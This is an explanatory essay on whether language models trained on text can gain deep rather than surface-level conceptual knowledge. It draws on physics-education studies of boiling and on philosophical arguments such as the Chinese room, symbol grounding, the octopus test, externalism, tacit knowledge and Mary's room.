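# Surface-level and deep conceptual knowledge in language models, and what training text can supply

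## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. When asked what boiling is, a current model gives a sound definition and the right temperature for water at sea level. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how well the model understands the concepts in such an answer. Many of them hold that text teaches a model how words go together but gives it only a shallow grasp of the concepts behind them. Others think that a model trained on enough text learns the concepts too.

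The claim that text falls short has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, no quantity of text can supply deep concepts, however large the model that learns from it. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun took roughly this position in an essay that described such systems as "doomed to a shallow understanding". In the weak form, text supplies deep concepts incompletely or inefficiently, because people rarely write some things down and a learner could get others from text only by reading far more than a child with eyes and hands would need. One clear case of a text-only model with a deep concept would refute the strong form but not the weak one, which concerns how much text supplies, for which concepts, and how efficiently.

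*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) described two camps. One camp, citing fluent output and high scores on standard tests, held that the models truly understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. The other held that a system with no experience or mental model of the world has learned the form of language without the meaning. The best-known illustration of this view is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable. Mitchell and Krakauer gave the example of the word "tickle", which people understand because they have bodies, whereas a model can only link it to other words.

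A 2022 survey asked researchers in language processing whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The statement is close to the strong claim, but each respondent had to decide what "nontrivial" meant, so some of the disagreement may have been about the word.

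### How a model learns from text

The basic training method is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For the sentence "At the summit of Everest, water boils at about 70 degrees," the model receives the words up to "about" and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose it gives "70" a probability of 0.1. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 2.3. If the probability were 0.9, the penalty would be about 0.1. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Developers repeat this over collections of text and code that often run to trillions of words (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

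A model can lower its penalty on the Everest sentence in several ways. It may store the sentence. It may learn that "Everest", "boils" and "70" tend to appear together. Or it may form something that works like the relation between altitude, air pressure and temperature, which would also lower its penalty on sentences about Quito and pressure cookers. No one could tell from the score on this one sentence which of these had happened.

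People on both sides therefore sometimes infer too much from the training method alone. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because a model was trained to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. It is also a mistake to infer that a model must have acquired a grasp of air pressure because having one would help it predict text.

### What a concept is, and what could make knowledge of it deep

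A concept here is whatever lets a thinker sort, reason about and act on a kind of thing. Mitchell and Krakauer use a stricter definition, in which concepts are internal mental models of categories, situations and events that include knowledge of causes. The looser definition is useful because it leaves open whether a model trained on text has concepts. Surface-level knowledge of a thing is knowing what people usually say about it without having the other abilities that normally go with saying it.

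"Deep" is the harder word, because writers use it for at least three different things. Boiling shows the differences well.

Knowledge of boiling can be deep because it is tied to experience and action. Someone who has cooked knows how a kettle sounds before it boils, how steam feels on the wrist and when to turn down the gas.

Knowledge can also be deep because it is usable in new cases. For example, if asked to make a beaker of water at 75°C boil without heating it, most schoolchildren can only suggest heating it in a kettle. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Boiling without heating* (2025) describes the solution, which is to draw some of the water into a syringe, push out all the air, seal the tip and pull back the plunger. The water then boils, and bubbles stream through it.

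And it can be deep because the underlying rule organises it. Every liquid gives off vapour, and for a pure liquid the pressure of that vapour, once it is in balance with the liquid, depends only on temperature. A bubble of vapour inside the liquid has to push back against the pressure outside, or it collapses. So a liquid boils at the temperature *T* where

vapour pressure at *T* = pressure on the liquid.

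Water boils when its vapor pressure equals the pressure around it. A kettle raises the vapor pressure by heating the water, while pulling back the plunger of a sealed syringe lowers the surrounding pressure. The surrounding pressure is also lower on Everest, which is why water boils there at about 70°C. A person who understands this rule sees all three as the same phenomenon.

People often have these kinds of depth together, but they can easily have one without another. Children see water boil from infancy, yet in a Korean study cited by the Royal Society of Chemistry, 71% of pupils mistook cases of boiling without heat for evaporation. Training that adds experience and vocabulary does not reliably teach the rule. *Enhancing sub-micro level understanding* (Härmälä-Braskén, 2025) followed 50 trainee primary teachers in Finland who boiled water in small groups and sat an exam six weeks later.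 Their use of the correct terms improved a great deal, but only half could explain with any precision what the molecules were doing.

Tümay (2014), *Prospective chemistry teachers' mental models of vapor pressure*, is the most useful of these studies here because it separates knowing a definition from being able to reason with it. All 85 trainee chemistry teachers described vapour pressure as the pressure that vapour particles exert, which is correct as far as it goes. Tümay then asked them to compare pairs of containers. In one pair, raising a piston gave the vapour more room at the same temperature. The vapour pressure ends up the same because more liquid evaporates until equilibrium returns. But 58.8% of the trainees reasoned as if the amount of vapour were fixed, and many used the ideal gas law to conclude that the pressure must fall. Across all the tasks, only 14.1% held the scientific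 model. If a language model produced this pattern, critics would rightly call it surface-level knowledge, but people also produce it after two semesters of university chemistry.

Some of Tümay's trainees did well on other tasks by using the idea of a shifting balance between liquid and vapour, but failed on the piston task. Several of those interviewed corrected themselves once the interviewer reminded them of this idea. They knew the rule, at least in part, but did not apply it to an unfamiliar case. People can also predict a new case without knowing the rule. A cook who has moved up a mountain and found that beans take longer can guess that they will take even longer in the next village up, with no idea why.

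It is hard to find a person who knows the physical rules of boiling but has never encountered anything hot. Even an engineer who calculates when liquid methane would boil under the air of Saturn's moon Titan, where nobody has watched it happen, has seen kettles boil. A text-only model would have the rules without the experience, which is part of why philosophers find these systems interesting.

Everyday experience can also mislead people about physical facts that they could learn from text. In *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang (2007) points out that pure water at normal pressure does not always boil at 100°C. The temperature varies by several degrees with the material of the vessel, and in the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc got water up to 112.2°C after shaking the dissolved air out of it for four weeks. People don't notice this variation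 in daily life because they nearly always boil water in the same sort of way, and the rule taught in school leaves it out. Chang learned of it from old scientific writings, could not quite believe it, and checked it in a laboratory.

### Where the surface and deep contrast comes from

The contrast between surface-level and deep knowledge comes from the psychology of expertise. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook, each typed on a card, to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked the students to sort the cards by how they would solve the problems, without using pencil or paper.

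The experts and novices made similar numbers of piles, averaging 8.4 and 8.6, and both groups repeated their sorting closely on a second try. The experts were slower at first, taking 45 seconds a problem compared with the novices' 30. But the novices and experts put different problems together. All eight novices paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy. Chi and colleagues defined surface structure as the objects in a problem, the physics terms it mentions and the physical arrangement it describes, and deep structure as "the underlying physics law applicable to a problem".

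Sorting problems by law and sorting them by appearance can produce the same piles, so Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which similar-looking problems could require different laws. One pair was identical except for the final question, which changed the law needed. A novice sorted the new set by appearance, placing two problems under "Conservation of Energy" because energy was mentioned in their stories, although the main principle in both was the conservation of momentum. A physics professor's sorting matched the intended grouping on all but one problem. In a further study, the researchers asked people to say all they could about inclined planes. One novice talked fluently about angles, masses and friction and mentioned the conservation of energy at the very end. An expert began with the laws and the conditions under which each applies.

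These are small numbers, and later studies suggest that depth in this sense comes in degrees rather than sharply dividing novices from experts. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave a similar task to about 400 students, 109 of whom got a set that included the seven original problems still available. None of the eight novices in 1981 had used a category such as Newton's second law or energy principles, but on those seven problems, 18% of the 109 students used Newton's second law and 31% used energy principles. Only 19% made a pile for inclined planes, compared with half of the 1981 novices. Their longer account, *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016), reports a large overlap between first-year students on the calculus-based course and physics graduate students. Hardiman,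 Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts judged mainly by deep structure but did clearly worse when surface similarity conflicted with it.

This research also covers only one kind of depth, which is recognizing the physical law that applies to a problem. The novices in the 1981 study had handled springs and ramps all their lives, but that experience did not help them see which law applied. The study's distinction between "surface" and "deep" therefore doesn't support the argument that models need bodies.

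Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, has since given the sorting test to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking. He used 60 of his own exam questions and the original sorting instruction. Unlike a novice, the model grouped the questions by method of solution, under headings such as momentum and collisions or electromagnetic induction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the exams did not vary surface features independently of physical laws, and a question that mentions a capacitor usually is a circuit question. The model's work on a problem about a scale in a lift is more persuasive. It solved the problem in symbols and showed that gravity cancels out, so it did not need to recalculate for the Moon. However, Kortemeyer had built a study around that problem a decade earlier, so it may have been in the model's training data.

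### What current systems learn from besides text

The systems people use in 2026 do not necessarily share the limits of text. Next-token prediction on a huge corpus produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. As Millière and Buckner describe, developers then train it on example conversations, and after that on answers that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful and honest ones. The most advanced models go through another stage that teaches them to write out intermediate steps before answering. Much of that stage is reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts, such as those that reach the right answer to a mathematics problem. The reward indicates whether the model's own attempt worked, which is information that no existing text contains.

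Many systems also learn from images. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" for large models that process pictures, computer code and commands to other software as well as language. In Kortemeyer's tests, GPT-3.5 could not process pictures, while GPT-5 Thinking scored 24 out of 26 on a standard test of reading motion graphs.

Training on images matters to both sides of the argument. Even if text cannot teach what red looks like, a model trained on photographs may have learned something about it. And when a 2026 system solves a hard new problem, its success doesn't show that text was enough, because text was not its only training data. Photographs still don't give a model any experience of handling objects, such as lifting a kettle.

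### What each kind of evidence could establish

Good answers alone are weak evidence of deep knowledge. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of which statement fits an argument. Other researchers noticed that words like "not" in the statements hinted at the right answer. When they rewrote the test to remove this clue, BERT scored roughly at chance. Wrong answers can also mislead, since a model may fail because of a test's format rather than its subject. Researchers therefore vary the cases, control the training or look inside the model, though these methods are not equally informative about the three senses of depth.

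| Kind of evidence | Tied to experience and action | Usable in new cases | Organised by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical results | When text leaves open what a word stands for | Little directly | Whether any learner could recover the rule, under stated assumptions |
| Studies of what writers omit | Which sights, feelings and movements go unwritten | Which ordinary cases a model would have to infer | Little, since textbooks state many rules outright |
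| Comparisons with people | Whether a model's judgements of touch or smell match those of people who have both | Whether models fail where people do | Whether models sort cases as experts do |
| Tests of use | Little, unless the task is physical | The most direct evidence | Indirect evidence, if only the rule would give the right answer |
| Training on an artificial world | Very little | Strong evidence, because the experimenter knows which cases are new | Strong evidence, because the experimenter wrote the rule |
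| Inspection of internals | Little | Whether the model relies on what it has stored | The most direct evidence, if altering the stored state changes the answer as the rule predicts |
| Record of deployed systems | Success or failure at physical work | Strong evidence, where no solution existed before | Indirect evidence, and the training is mixed |

The column on experience has the least in it, partly because one version of the question can be answered without an experiment. If deep knowledge of boiling requires having felt steam, then a text-only model lacks it by definition, and the strong claim is true but not very informative. The claim becomes worth testing when its defenders add that, without this experience, the model will also be unable to solve some problems or find some rules.

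## Arguments that patterns of words cannot supply meaning

The strong claim that no amount of text could supply deep concepts rests more on thought experiments than on tests. The best-known thought experiments date from 1980, 1990 and 2020. Writers often treat them as one argument, but each depends on a different premise, so a reply that weakens one may not weaken another.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to some researchers' claims that story-reading programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the stories. Such a program could read that a man stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger arrived burnt, and answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story never said so.

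Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that, unknown to him, are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. His argument runs:

1. A computer program works only by handling symbols according to their shapes.
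2. A person could do everything a Chinese-answering program does, and give perfect answers, without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program, whatever the program, is not enough for understanding.

Nearly all the dispute is about the second premise and how much follows from it. According to the "systems reply", the man is only one component, and the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

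This answer assumes that if something inside Searle understood Chinese, then Searle would too, which his opponents deny. The picture of a man with a rulebook also makes the process seem much smaller than it would be. Take a language model with 100 billion weights, each used once per token. Someone doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,000 years to produce a single token. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about what a system like that understands.

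Even if Searle's argument succeeds, it shows little about text in particular. Searle considered a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and replied that the man in the room would just receive more symbols, some of them from the camera. On his view, a robot that cooked dinner would understand boiling no better than a chatbot does. He also assumed that the program's answers were perfect, so his argument gives no reason to expect a text-only model to fail at any task.

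### The learner with only a dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), accepted Searle's conclusion about pure symbol handling but thought that the senses could help. He asked the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Looking up one unknown word leads only to other unknown words. As a way to learn a second language he thought this difficult but not hopeless, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, drawing on their own first language and their knowledge of the world. As a way to learn a first language he thought it impossible. The reasoning is:

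1. In a purely symbolic system, symbols connect only to other symbols.
2. Going from symbol to symbol never reaches what any of them stands for, unless some already connect to things by another route.
3. So the symbols in such a system have no meaning of their own, only the meaning that readers give them.

The argument depends on its second premise, which requires less contact with the world than people sometimes suppose. In Harnad's example, someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight, and is told that a zebra is a "horse with stripes", can recognise the first zebra they see. Once a basic stock of words is connected to things, the rest of the language can be connected through descriptions. Harnad did not say how large the stock must be.

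Harnad's 1990 definition of a symbol system excluded neural networks, which he hoped would connect names to the output of the senses. Today's language models are neural networks, but the text-only ones receive only symbols, so they face his problem without being the kind of system he described. Their training text is also much richer than a dictionary, since it includes what people wrote while cooking, arguing and mending boats. Whether the patterns in such text could determine what its words stand for is partly a mathematical question, on which there are proofs under stated assumptions.

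### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this line of thought to language models. In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

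The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A talked about ropes and nails. But when a bear then chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has no useful answer.

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between it and something outside language, in particular what speakers use it to communicate.
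2. Text alone does not contain enough information for a learner to recover that relation.
3. So a system that learns from text alone does not learn meaning.

Bender and Koller added a prediction that Searle had not made, which is that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

Here too the second premise matters most. Their case for it is largely that meanings are missing from the training data. But learners often work out things that are missing from their data. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced the movement. Human concepts produced the text in a similar way. Their absence from the text therefore doesn't rule out that a learner could recover them, though a learner may still be unable to.

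Bender and Koller imagined a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and must then say what a new program outputs. They thought this was plainly impossible, but colleagues pointed out that the code contains unit tests, in which programmers write down what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. They counted this as partial grounding.

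In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), the language researcher Julian Michael replied that no special equipment is necessary. The text after `assertEquals(f(x),` is nearly always the value of f at x, so a model can predict it by working out what the program does. This seems right, and ordinary prose offers similar examples, such as laboratory reports, which describe what someone did and then what happened.

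### Whether the octopus needed more text

The story combines two kinds of failure. The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a pile of objects, however many messages it read, because nothing has linked the word to anything it has seen. That is a failure in principle, though not a surprising one. Its failure to help with the bear is different, because it arises from the fact that nobody on the cable had ever discussed bears.

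The cable also carries very little text. If A and B typed 20,000 words a day between them, they would need about 137,000 years to match each trillion words in a training corpus. Even then, the octopus would have seen only two people's chat about island life, whereas the corpus includes hunting memoirs, park rangers' advice and instructions for making spears.

Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text would help. They replied that the amount doesn't matter, because the octopus in their thought experiment can listen for as long as it likes. People always have new things to say, they argued, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. A learner that only stored pairs would have to do this, but not one that extracted general rules. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models extract such rules.

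When Bender and Koller gave the plea for help from their bear example to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Within months, the blogger Gwern Branwen got reasonable advice from its successor, GPT-3, though only after some work on the wording of the request. Michael suspected that GPT-3 was reproducing published guidance on wildlife, which is less impressive than inventing a defence. Still, GPT-2's failure had depended on the model and its data.

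Michael also stressed that Bender and Koller meant the scenes as illustrations. They claimed only that some test would expose the octopus, so passing any particular test cannot refute them. They treated translation similarly. They wrote that if systems trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as systems trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But one could instead say that accurate translation does not require understanding. Critics could say the same about any ability a model acquired. If they always did, they would have given up the prediction that some test would expose the model, and only the definition of meaning would remain.

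A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Michael imagined that the octopus had learned from the cable how every colour word ranks from light to dark, from warm to cool and from vivid to washed out, without knowing what any of those scales are. It then comes ashore, where A shows it examples of light, dark, warm and so on. It can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concluded that it had learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. The case resembles Harnad's zebra, except that most of the learning happens before the contact with things instead of after it. If this is possible, the question is how little contact would be enough.

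### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill also reject the premise that meaning is a link to something outside language. Many meaningful expressions, such as "perpetual motion machine", refer to nothing. Even when a word refers to ordinary objects, they argue, that link is not what matters most. A country could issue postage stamps made of clear glass or stamps too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Each of these would be a stamp because of how it relates to other concepts. Someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. Philosophers call a concept's place among other concepts its conceptual role.

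Their best example is the physics equation *f* = *m*·*a*, which relates force, mass and acceleration but does not by itself define any of them. Most people who use the equation can say very little about what mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about mass are not meaningless.

If this is right, the connections between symbols that Harnad saw as an endless loop are a large part of meaning, and text provides plenty of evidence about them. Researchers would have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it had concepts. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the view suits knowledge organised by a rule better than knowledge tied to experience. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, grant that the octopus does not know what a coconut looks like, and think that perception and action may give machines the richest understanding.

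Millière and Buckner raise two serious difficulties. In the philosopher Ned Block's original theory, conceptual roles ran from sensory input to behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any ordinary sense. It is also unclear whether statistical links between words amount to inferences or only imitate them.

The philosopher Christoph Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, disputes a conclusion that the computer scientist Christopher Manning drew from the word "shehnai". Someone who has never encountered a shehnai, but hears that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, has learned part of the word's meaning. Manning concluded that language models learn meanings in the same way, through connections between words. Durt replies that the explanation works for people because they already understand "Indian" and "oboe", and that a learner who understood no words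 would gain nothing from it. Harnad made the same point about trying to learn a first language from a dictionary. Piantadosi and Hill can answer this objection only if a large enough web of relations is meaningful as a whole even though no single word in it was meaningful to begin with. They think it is, Durt disagrees, and neither side has a decisive argument.

### Reference through a community

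Another reply to Harnad is that, even if the loop is real, a speaker may not need to escape it personally. The philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. Yet if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false, which it could not be unless that person's word "beech" meant beeches. The speaker knows nothing that distinguishes the two trees. The word gets its reference from its history in the community and from experts, to whom ordinary speakers defer.

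Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have believed the same things about what they called "water" and drawn the same inferences, but they would have been talking about different liquids. Philosophers call the view that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head externalism. The example is a problem for Piantadosi and Hill, who say that having the right relations between concepts allows one to determine the reference, because people on both planets have the same relations between concepts but refer to different liquids.

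Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models. If ants crawling over sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they have said nothing. But if Luke, a student whose only information about Peano is one mistaken sentence in an article, texts the same words to a friend, he has said something false about Peano (Gödel proved it). Unlike the ants, Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. A model that learned from the same article received words with the same history, so perhaps its words refer too.

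Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the important question is whether a language model belongs to the linguistic community, and that its lack of experience doesn't settle whether its words refer to things. They do not claim to have proved that the words refer. Their conclusion is about the words, which could refer even if the model itself does not refer to anything by using them.

The most common objection is that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises this objection, arguing that externalism alone does not show that models' words refer, since someone can be ignorant of a thing and still intend to refer to it. Millière and Buckner describe several answers. Koch holds that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp holds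 that mechanical repetition is enough to pass a name on. Both answers have more trouble with new names. For example, a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and name the picture's parts, and those names have no earlier users to borrow from.

Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied to Mandelkern and Linzen in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024). As internalists, they hold that meaning depends mainly on what is in the speaker's mind. They accept Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for a narrow class of expressions, such as "Peano", but warn against extending it to reference in general. That restriction is reasonable, because a name like "Peano" has one bearer and a history that leads back to him, while it is much less clear what the history of "nearly" or "justice" would lead back to.

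Externalism also fails to address part of Bender and Koller's argument, as Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn how words relate to the world. A model's words could relate to the world, which is the question Mandelkern and Linzen take up, even if the model had learned nothing about that relation.

### Which kind of grounding matters

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière tried to sort out these disagreements in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, named after the lists of numbers, or vectors, that models compute with. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists the five kinds of grounding they distinguish. Referential grounding connects a system's states to things in the world, and sensorimotor grounding connects them to perception and movement. The others are relational (links among words), communicative (what partners in a conversation share)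 and epistemic (links to a source of knowledge). Mollo and Millière hold that the dispute is about referential grounding, and that a system can have it without sensorimotor grounding.

Their account of how it could arise, as Millière and Buckner summarise it, depends on what an internal state was selected to do. A frog has a brain state that is usually triggered by flies and occasionally by a bee. If evolution selected that state for catching flies, its response to a bee is a mistake about flies rather than a correct detection of flies-or-bees. Training a language model also selects internal states. Next-token prediction selects them for predicting words, which on the face of it has nothing to do with representing the world accurately. But when developers then train the model on people's rankings of its answers, they favour states that help it give accurate answers. Those states could acquire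 the function of tracking facts, and could then misrepresent them.

On this view, which is unusual in the debate, adding a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. But the view does not show that text alone is enough, because the rankings carry information about the world from the people who supply them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models therefore get round the grounding problem without solving it, since whatever grounding they have comes from people. Mollo and Millière can reply that much of what people know also came from others. Both accounts fit the same training process, and they differ over whether a second-hand connection to the world counts as grounding.

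Sensorimotor grounding is the kind of grounding that a text-only model most obviously lacks. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a thinker does not need it in principle. He argued that there could be a "pure thinker" with no senses, which might do arithmetic, for example, but would not know what red looks like. If such a thinker is possible, a model's inability to see or touch is not enough to show that it cannot think, though this does not show that any language model is a pure thinker.

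### Referring to elms without knowing about them

Even if externalists are right that a model's words refer, it doesn't follow that the model has any deep concepts. Their best examples are of people who refer to things they know almost nothing about. Luke refers to Peano although his one substantive belief about the man is false. The trainee chemistry teachers in Tümay's study who wrongly expected vapour pressure to fall were still referring to vapour pressure, which is why their answers were mistakes. People can refer to things they barely understand, and if models can too, reference is equally poor evidence of what models understand.

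Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can ask for elm planks at a timber yard and be understood, but choosing the planks well requires some of what a forester or carpenter knows. Books describe part of that knowledge, such as the elm's lopsided leaf bases and the beech's smooth grey bark, but the carpenter may never have put the rest into words.

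## Arguments that much human knowledge is not in words

Many people besides carpenters may know things they have never put into words, and someone who had read everything ever written would still not know those things.

### Browning and LeCun's essay

Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language*, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2022. Browning works on the philosophy of AI, and LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was then chief AI scientist at Meta. They were arguing against an old view on which knowing something just means having the right sentence in mind and seeing how it connects to other true sentences. If that were right, a big enough encyclopedia could contain all knowledge. They reasoned as follows:

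1. Every way of representing the world keeps some information and drops the rest. Language is good at separate objects, their properties and their relations. It is bad at irregular shapes, movements and brushwork.
2. A sentence conveys little by itself, so readers have to fill in the rest from what they already know.
3. Much of what they fill in is non-verbal. They learned it by looking, handling things and copying other people.
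4. A model trained only on language lacks this background, so its understanding is shallow.

For the first step, they ask what "Either Picasso or Twombly" would look like as a picture. A sentence can easily say that one of two artists painted something, which a picture can't do, but a picture shows brushwork that a page of prose would describe badly. For the second, they note that "the box was in the pen" makes sense only to someone who knows that boxes fit in playpens and not in ink pens. They also cite research on children's reading, which suggests that knowing the topic matters more than general reading strategies.

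The fourth step is the weakest. Browning and LeCun accept that models recover a good deal of background from the surrounding text. A word like "carburetor" appears almost only in writing about engines, so a model can infer the context from a single sentence containing it. They also accept that prediction produces "some genuine understanding", because a model often has to solve a puzzle to predict its answer. Their conclusion therefore also assumes that the rest of the background does not appear in text in any form a model could learn from. They support this assumption partly with examples of what the models of 2022 could not do.

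Those examples dated quickly. Browning and LeCun wrote that a model could explain long division but not do it, and that it had the memory of "roughly a paragraph", so a user could trick it by being inconsistent every few minutes. Today's models can take in whole books at once. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) reports in *Language Is Not All You Need* that by December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard American school mathematics contest. Long division was also an odd example because textbooks explain the method and give worked examples, so a model that couldn't do it had failed to learn something that text does contain. The later success doesn't refute the essay either, because by then developers were rewarding models for correct answers as well as training them on text.

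Other examples in the essay do not depend on the model. Reading a musical score differs from hearing the music, and both differ from being able to play it. The small adjustments that keep a surfer on a wave are hard to put into words for any reader, human or machine. LeCun still holds the general view. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

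### Knowing how and tacit knowledge

Philosophers have long distinguished between explaining a thing and being able to do it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1946) opposed the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then applying it. His main argument is a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* sets out. Suppose that cooking well meant following a recipe. People can follow a recipe well or badly. If following it well required further instructions, the cook would need instructions for following those too, and would never start cooking. So some ability to act intelligently has to come before the use of instructions.

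Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson later argued that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that", in a paper that Navarro (2019) calls unexpected and influential. On their view, someone who can ride a bicycle knows that a certain way of moving is a way to ride. They added that the rider has to grasp this fact in a practical way, so even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a book could teach anyone to ride.

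Ryle's regress counts against a program that works by looking up stored sentences, as many early AI programs did. It has less force against a neural network, whose knowledge Browning and LeCun themselves describe as a kind of know-how. A language model acquires its know-how through practice at predicting text, so its skills depend on what that practice covers. Ryle's examples of knowing how in *The Concept of Mind* included making jokes, talking grammatically, playing chess, fishing and arguing. People can do most of these, though not fishing, entirely in writing.

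The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowing" for what people know but cannot put into words. His standard example was a familiar face, which people can pick out from a thousand others without being able to say how. He explained this in terms of attention. When you recognise a friend, you rely on features such as the shape of the nose and the distance between the eyes, but you attend to the face as a whole. If you switch your attention to the nose, you stop seeing it as part of the face, and it loses the meaning it had there.

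This explains why people are bad at reporting their own skills, but someone might still be able to describe those skills by other means, for instance by measuring faces.

### Mary and the colour red

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) imagined a brilliant scientist called Mary who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She specialises in vision and learns every physical fact about what happens when people see a ripe tomato and call it red. Then she leaves the room and sees colour for herself. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something.

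He used the story against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. If Mary knew all the physical facts and still had something to learn, then some facts are not physical. The argument about text depends only on the weaker claim that Mary lacked something before she left the room, whatever that was. A text-only model is worse off than Mary, because she has seen shapes, movement and shades of grey, and she knows far more about vision than anyone has written down.

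David Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, replied that people in Mary's position gain abilities, not information. His example was Vegemite, a yeast spread. Someone who has tasted it can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis found it unsurprising that lessons cannot give people these abilities. *The Ability Hypothesis*, by Zakeri and Ghasemi, quotes him as saying that people go wrong here because they confuse knowing how with knowing that, two kinds of knowledge that Ryle distinguished.

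Lewis also described a machine that stores information, reasons with it, and makes a template of each pattern it meets so that it can recognise the pattern later. If the machine has a full description of a pattern it has never met, it still has no template and can't recognise the pattern. Lewis held that it lacks an ability but no information, or at most that it lacks the information "in usable form". The machine is a good analogy for a text-only model that has read all about red.

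A multimodal model can pick out red things in photographs, so it has something like Lewis's templates. But Lewis was writing about recognising an experience, and a system could sort tomatoes by colour without having any experience to recognise. Paul Raymont objected to Lewis that no set of abilities amounts to knowing what an experience is like. He appealed to an old puzzle about whether a blind person who gained sight could recognise a cube by sight at once. If they could, they already had the ability to recognise a cube by sight before they had ever seen one.

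According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, many physicalists prefer a different reply, that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. The entry compares her to John, who knows that John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John. When he realises where he is, he learns something, though arguably not a new fact. On this reply, as on Lewis's, Mary lacks something until she sees colour.

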